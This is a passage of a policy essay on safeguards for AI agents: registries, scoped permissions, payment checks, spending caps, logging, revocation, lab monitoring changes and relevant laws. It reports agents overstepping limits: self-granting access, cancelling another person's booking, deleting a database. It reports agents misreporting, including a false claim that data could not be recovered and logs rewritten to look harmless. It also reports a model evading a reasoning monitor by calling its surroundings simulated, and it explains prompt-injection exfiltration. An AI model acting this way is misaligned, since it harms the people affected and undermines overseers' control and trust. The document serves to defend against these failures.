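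Sealing the owner's name doesn't prevent tracking. If an agent uses the same pseudonym everywhere, a pharmacy and a recruitment agency can still link their records of it. The registry could issue a different pseudonym for each website, but then one website couldn't warn another about a dangerous agent without going through the registry. That would make the registry very powerful, and it would also know every website an agent used unless its designers prevented it.

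An organisation that holds the names can also look at them. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a company called Persona keeps users' IDs and selfies, and Anthropic can view the records through Persona's platform when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. That is a reasonable way to handle appeals, but it means only company policy and contract restrict access to the records. A stronger safeguard would require two independent organisations to agree before anyone could open a record. Neither arrangement protects people if a court or government can order the organisations involved to open the records.

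Collecting the records also creates a risk. ID Tech Wire reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, has raised concerns about a few vendors holding so much sensitive identity data. If facial data is stolen, people can't replace it as they would a password.

The hardest part is deciding how much proof of harm the registry should require before it reveals a name. Suppose the nurse's hospital says that her post is defamatory and asks the registry who she is. If an accusation is enough, the hospital can identify and fire her before anyone decides whether the post was true. But if the hospital has to prove its whole case first, Shambaugh would also have to prove his, against an owner he couldn't question about what the agent had been told.

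American courts often require some evidence before they order a website to identify an anonymous critic. A registry could follow the same rule. It would protect the nurse against a baseless claim if she could afford a lawyer, or if the court examined the evidence carefully when she had none. It would protect her less in a country where criticising a hospital is itself an offence.

Sealing works better for purchases than for speech. The kettle shop already has a customer's payment details and address, so a sealed record adds little to what is already known about her. But the nurse could previously post without giving anyone her name, and a registry would create a record that her employer could later try to open.

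## What safeguards does wider access call for?

A registry of owners could have helped Scott Shambaugh get an agent suspended, but only after it had posted its attack on him. Preventing the harm requires limiting what an agent can do before it acts. The right limits depend on what the agent can access, since one that only reads recipes doesn't need a spending cap.

The table starts with the narrowest access. Each row adds to the ones above it, so an agent that can spend money also needs the safeguards for reading and posting.

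| Access | New harm | Safeguard | Who must apply it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Planted instructions steer the agent; private files leak | A list of permitted sites; no access to files the task doesn't need | The owner | Instructions planted on a permitted site |
| Posting on one platform | Attacks on people, published secrets, bad advice to other agents | The owner's approval for posts about named people; a way for victims to get the agent suspended | The owner; the platform | Harm done before anyone reports the post |
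| Acting in the owner's accounts | Unwanted orders, messages and deletions in her name | Narrow, expiring permission; separate credentials; fresh confirmation before irreversible acts | The service; the owner | A harmful act that the permission covers |
| Opening new accounts | Accounts the owner doesn't know about; a return after a ban | Approval for each registration; a record linking the account to its owner | The owner; the service | Accounts opened with disposable mailboxes |
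| Spending money | Losses that nobody can reverse | A cap and an automatic stop that the agent can't change | The bank, card company or trading platform | Bad purchases below the cap |
| Renting computers or starting other agents | Copies that keep running after the owner withdraws permission | A shared budget; revocation that reaches every sub-agent; a contact who can shut them down | The owner; the hosting company | Agents with their own money or stolen credentials |

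An agent can leak private information just by reading web pages, because every request for a page also sends something out. A planted instruction can get an agent to request a web address that contains a line from its owner's private notes, and whoever runs that website can then read the line. A list of permitted sites blocks the request if software outside the model enforces the list.

Training makes models better at ignoring planted instructions, but an owner can't rely on training alone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report* that attackers who get ten tries still succeed about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance, that would be about 7% per try, which is a high rate for an agent that reads strangers' text all day.

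### Permissions in the agent's own name

An owner can share her password with an agent or give it a separate credential with narrow permissions. Sharing the password is quicker to set up, but it lets the agent do everything she can do in her account.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant that could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that the person in charge of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself, although nobody had told it to. If it had been using a borrowed administrator account, it might have succeeded, and the log would have shown only the administrator's name.

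An agent with its own credential appears in the log as itself, and its owner can cut off its access without changing her password. A narrow permission, like the token for the kettle, also limits what the agent can do.

American payment law gives owners another reason not to share passwords. Under the federal rules for electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a customer who gives an agent her credentials is presumed to have authorised its transfers, even ones she never intended, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. She generally bears the loss unless she had already told the bank that the agent no longer had her permission. She has more room to dispute a credit card purchase that doesn't arrive as agreed.

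An agent with valid permission can still make a bad decision. Liivak (2026) gives the example of an agent that applies for a benefit its owner isn't eligible for, in *The infrastructure that makes agent-compatible public services possible*. PYMNTS points out in *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* that someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 hasn't agreed to a nonrefundable fare.

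### One payment and its checks

Suppose an owner wants to rent a holiday cottage, and the landlord asks for a $400 deposit by bank transfer. She tells her agent to pay it. A careful bank could handle the payment like this:

1. The agent finds the landlord's account details. In her banking app, the owner permits it to pay up to $400 to that account before 6 p.m.
2. The agent sends the payment request with its own credential, and the bank checks who sent it.
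3. The bank compares the amount, recipient and time with the permission, and checks that she hasn't withdrawn it.
4. The bank applies its own limits. Because this is her first transfer to the landlord, it asks her to confirm on her phone, showing the recipient, the amount and a warning that it may be unable to recover the money.
5. She confirms with her fingerprint, which the agent can't supply.
6. The bank pays once and sends her a receipt. If the connection fails and the agent repeats the request, the bank returns the same receipt without paying again.

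Now suppose that after step 1 the agent reads an email with "new" bank details for the landlord. Its request fails at step 3 because the recipient has changed. Tsipursky argues in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* that any such change should cancel an earlier approval, even if the owner gave it two minutes ago. The agent would have to ask the owner again, giving her a chance to notice the unfamiliar account.

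If the cottage was a fraud from the start, the payment passes every check and she still loses $400, because the bank has confirmed that she approved the transfer without confirming that the cottage exists.

An emailed link would be a poor substitute for her fingerprint, because an agent that reads her mailbox could click it.

### When the agent doesn't declare itself

In this example the agent identifies itself to the bank. An agent that works in its owner's browser may not, and it may look to the bank like an ordinary customer who has logged in.

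Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, recommends that services check any evidence an agent presents of who runs it and what its owner allowed. Before allowing a consequential action, the service should also limit the action itself, for example with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the result.

Loosemore advises services to treat a login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person is acting. A diagram in the briefing includes the rule "No signature, no entry", but that rule can work only at an access point built for agents. An agent that a bank rejects there can try again through the customer's browser. The bank would then have no agent credential or permission to check, but the limits and the confirmation on the customer's phone would still apply, as they would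 to a thief who had stolen her password.

Holistic AI (2026), a company that sells AI governance software, reports that a man who was fourth on the waiting list for a class at an Australian gym asked his OpenClaw agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. Without being told to remove anyone, it cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the list, and it could not undo the cancellation.

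The gym could have stopped the agent by letting members cancel only their own bookings, but a signature naming the agent's owner would not have stopped it. The restriction would also have stopped any member who tried to cancel someone else's booking by hand.

Limits on actions inconvenience people who don't use agents, because a bank that can't tell agents from customers has to ask everyone for the same confirmation. The limits are easier to design for payments than for other services. A bank can cap a transfer at $400, but a housing office has no obvious equivalent for a repair complaint. Loosemore admits to not knowing whether the approach will work for benefits, health and housing.

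### Caps that the agent can't raise

A spending cap is more reliable when it is set on the account the money comes from, because the model may not follow a cap in the agent's instruction file. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase keeps its limits for trading agents on its own servers, and only the account holder can change them, according to The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading*. Account holders can limit the size of each trade and the total over 24 hours, and can have trading stop once their portfolio has lost a certain percentage.

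The limits work better together. With only a $100 cap per trade, an agent could commit $20,000 through 200 bad trades. Adding a $500 daily limit would stop it after five $100 trades in a day. The percentage stop covers losses that build up over weeks, but it only blocks new trades, so the agent's existing holdings can keep losing value. Coinbase's customers bear these losses themselves.

An agent can also waste a lot of money before anyone knows, even if it stays under its cap. In *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, Popov imagines an agent with a $200,000 advertising budget that moves $1,000 an hour into a new mix of adverts. The first useful sales figures arrive after 48 hours, when the agent has committed $48,000. Popov would set a smaller limit for untested spending, such as $12,000. The agent would reach that limit after 12 hours and have to wait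 another 36 for the figures.

Popov adds that an agent must not be able to reset the count by giving the work to a second agent. The cap therefore has to cover all of the owner's agents, which is easiest when they all spend from one account.

### Undoing, recording and stopping

Confirmation matters less when the owner can reverse a mistake. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's database without permission. The agent wrongly claimed the data couldn't be recovered, but the customer restored it from a saved checkpoint. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes software that saves such checkpoints regularly and can restore files after an agent changes them.

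An owner can restore a deleted file from her own backup. Bank transfers and actions in systems she doesn't control are harder to undo, and she can't take back an email that a stranger has already read. It makes sense to let an agent edit files that have backups and to require confirmation for messages and transfers to outsiders.

If something goes wrong anyway, investigators need a record of who was responsible. Tsipursky recommends recording the agent, the limits of its authority, who approved the act, the exact version that person saw and the decision. The record has to be kept where the agent can't edit it, since the agent in the UK institute's test rewrote its earlier activity to look harmless.

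Anyone harmed by an agent needs a contact who reads complaints promptly and can stop it. If an agent runs every half hour and its owner checks complaints once a day, it could run as many as 48 times before the owner reads a complaint. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for the New South Wales government, recommends being able to isolate an agent, reverse its actions or take over from it manually.

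Stopping the main agent may not stop the agents it has started. Suppose an owner withdraws a shopping agent's permission while its sub-agents are dealing with different shops. Each shop could check with whoever issued the original permission before accepting an order. The withdrawal would then take effect immediately, but the issuer would learn about every order, and the shops couldn't sell to agents while the issuer's system was down.

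Alternatively, each sub-agent could have a pass that expires after ten minutes unless the main agent renews it. If the main agent lost its own permission, it could no longer renew the passes. Shops wouldn't have to contact anyone to check a pass, but a sub-agent could keep buying for up to ten minutes after the main agent lost its permission.

Neither method covers credentials that came from somewhere else. Claude Mythos 5, for example, used a free disposable email address to open an account on a public software registry during one of the break-ins that Anthropic investigated. An owner who lets agents open accounts or rent machines needs a list of those accounts and machines so that she can shut each one down. If an agent leaves one off the list, only the company that hosts that account or machine may be able to shut it down.

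### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic already had some of these safeguards when their agents broke into other companies' systems, but didn't apply them to all their tests.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced stronger isolation for tests and a two-week pause in some of the company's training. Automated monitors now have to examine training runs and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff are expected to pause any activity that triggers a highest-priority alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

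The 30-minute rule may be the most useful of these changes. In June, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. Now they need a reason to let a test continue, and they pause it if they are in doubt.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents without authority. It also reports that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

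This result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own test on an incident the company already understood. OpenAI had also used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, so the test may overstate how well they would detect the next break-in, which may look different.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the new measures as hard to judge before OpenAI published its technical report, which came eight days later. Hugging Face's chief executive told Fortune that watching agents' logs closely is "101 of agent monitoring". In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed nonpublic files on a Medicare statistics website, according to Biometric Update. The confirmation came after OpenAI announced its changes, but the access may have happened before them.

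### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one safeguard, the way its tests were set up. Anthropic now has software that monitors for attempts to leave a test or reach the internet unexpectedly. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused some tests and training, and asked outside testers to adopt a set of rules.

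Two of the rules would help ordinary owners too. Testers should confirm that a task is possible, because agents often look for forbidden routes when it isn't. They should also write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the agent that it has no access. If that statement is false and the agent finds the internet, it has reason to think the internet is simulated.

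In a later assessment, Anthropic tested its safeguards on the three incidents it had disclosed in July:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Reliably caught the behaviour |
| Filters against hacking on the public model Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Filters on dangerous actions in Claude Code, a programming tool | Would have blocked two of the three |
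| New monitors that check an agent's reasoning afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

The reasoning monitor, which is also an AI model, failed because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor concluded that nobody was being harmed. An owner who uses one model to supervise another should therefore have the supervising model check the agent's actions as well as its stated reasons.

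Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even the lower rate would be unacceptable in a shopping agent. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet.

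The assessment also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company did not find it until August. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the earlier incidents. That was a fair criticism of the old monitoring, since Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's announcement. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

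### Which duties are law?

Most rules written specifically for agents are voluntary, and most binding AI laws are about the companies that develop models.

| Rule | Status | Who is covered | Whom it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Companies that develop AI and those that use it professionally | It requires people to be told that they are dealing with an AI, but not whose it is |
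| California's frontier AI law | Law | Developers of the most capable models | The developer |
| California's AB 316 | Law | Defendants in lawsuits over harm from AI | Nobody; the victim has to find the defendant first |
| Federal order on testing models, June 2026 | Voluntary | Developers that choose to take part | The developer |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | The six technology companies that signed | The companies, which promised internal controls and outside auditors |
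| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents there | A responsible person or department, within the organisation |
| Visa's rules for agent payments | Contract | Companies that let agents pay through Visa | The company, which must register |

These rules generally don't require people who run agents at home to be identifiable to strangers. The EU AI Act's duties for users don't apply to personal, non-professional activity, so they probably wouldn't have applied to MJ Rathbun's owner. The Act will require professional users of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep logs and arrange human oversight, but lawmakers have postponed those duties until at least December 2027.

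An older California law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The sample OpenClaw instruction never to identify as AI in public posts could lead a business to break this law. An owner can comply by disclosing that the account is a bot, without giving their own name.

The federal order lets the government examine advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers can decline, as Newsday reports. The order doesn't cover the thousands of people who may later run agents on those models.

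Singapore's guidance is much closer to the safeguards in this section. IMDA, the government agency that oversees the country's digital industries, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in 2026. The framework recommends limiting agents' tools and requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department (Human Resources Online, *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*).

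That link helps an organisation find which of its staff is responsible. The organisation doesn't have to show the link to outsiders, or follow the framework at all, but it remains legally accountable for what its agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

An owner is easiest to identify when her agent spends money through a bank. The bank has usually checked who she is. Mondaq reports that Visa also requires companies offering agent payments to authenticate the user's instruction and keep records of it. An agent that only posts, as MJ Rathbun did, may never trigger such a check.

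### Approvals that people wave through

An approval request protects an owner only if she reads it. Suppose an agent asks for approval 60 times a day and one request in a thousand is harmful. The owner would see a harmful one about every 17 days, after approving roughly a thousand others. Fintech News Singapore reports that Singapore's framework warns of this "automation bias", in which people trust a system too much because it has worked well before.

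Professionals make the same mistake. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer.

An experiment with OpenClaw also suggests that approvals can't make up for a weak model. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, ran 47 attack scenarios on six models, with and without an added layer that flagged risky actions for approval. Attacks that the layer didn't flag were not submitted for approval. With Claude Opus 4.6, the layer raised the share of attacks blocked from 83.0% to 91.5%. With DeepSeek V3.2, the share rose from 17.0% to 19.1%, or one more attack.

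Shan and colleagues didn't test the layer with real people approving the requests, so their figures don't account for owners who tap "yes" without reading. Tsipursky suggests measuring how often people do this by having an agent present a convincing purchase and then quietly change one of its terms. If most employees miss the change, the company needs fewer or clearer requests.

It seems reasonable to let a personal agent read and draft freely and make small purchases within limits set in advance, and to require confirmation only for large payments, new recipients, deletions without a backup and posts about named people. The owner would still lose some of the benefit of an agent that works at night, because a confirmation request at 4 a.m. has to wait until she wakes up.

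### Costs for small developers and open-source software

Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity they watch. At that rate, an agent that costs $168 a week to run would cost about $34 more with monitoring. A large company can afford this more easily than a student with a hobby project.

Biometric Update warns that broad rules requiring testing before release would burden smaller developers and delay legitimate security research. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes adding duties only where a model has serious hacking ability and people are foreseeably exposed to it. This would spare most small projects, but it would not cover an agent that does harm with ordinary skills, such as writing a blog post.

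Open-source software is particularly hard to regulate through its developers. The volunteers who maintain a program like OpenClaw don't know everyone who installs it and can't switch off a stranger's copy. If the law made them include a confirmation step, a careless owner could delete it from the code. Safe default settings would still help, because many owners never change them.

Banks, platforms and hosting companies are better placed to enforce limits, because an agent needs accounts with them whichever program it runs on. But small services can't all afford the same checks. A cooking forum run by volunteers needs a way to suspend an agent and slow down new accounts, but it can't reasonably be expected to verify owners as a bank does.
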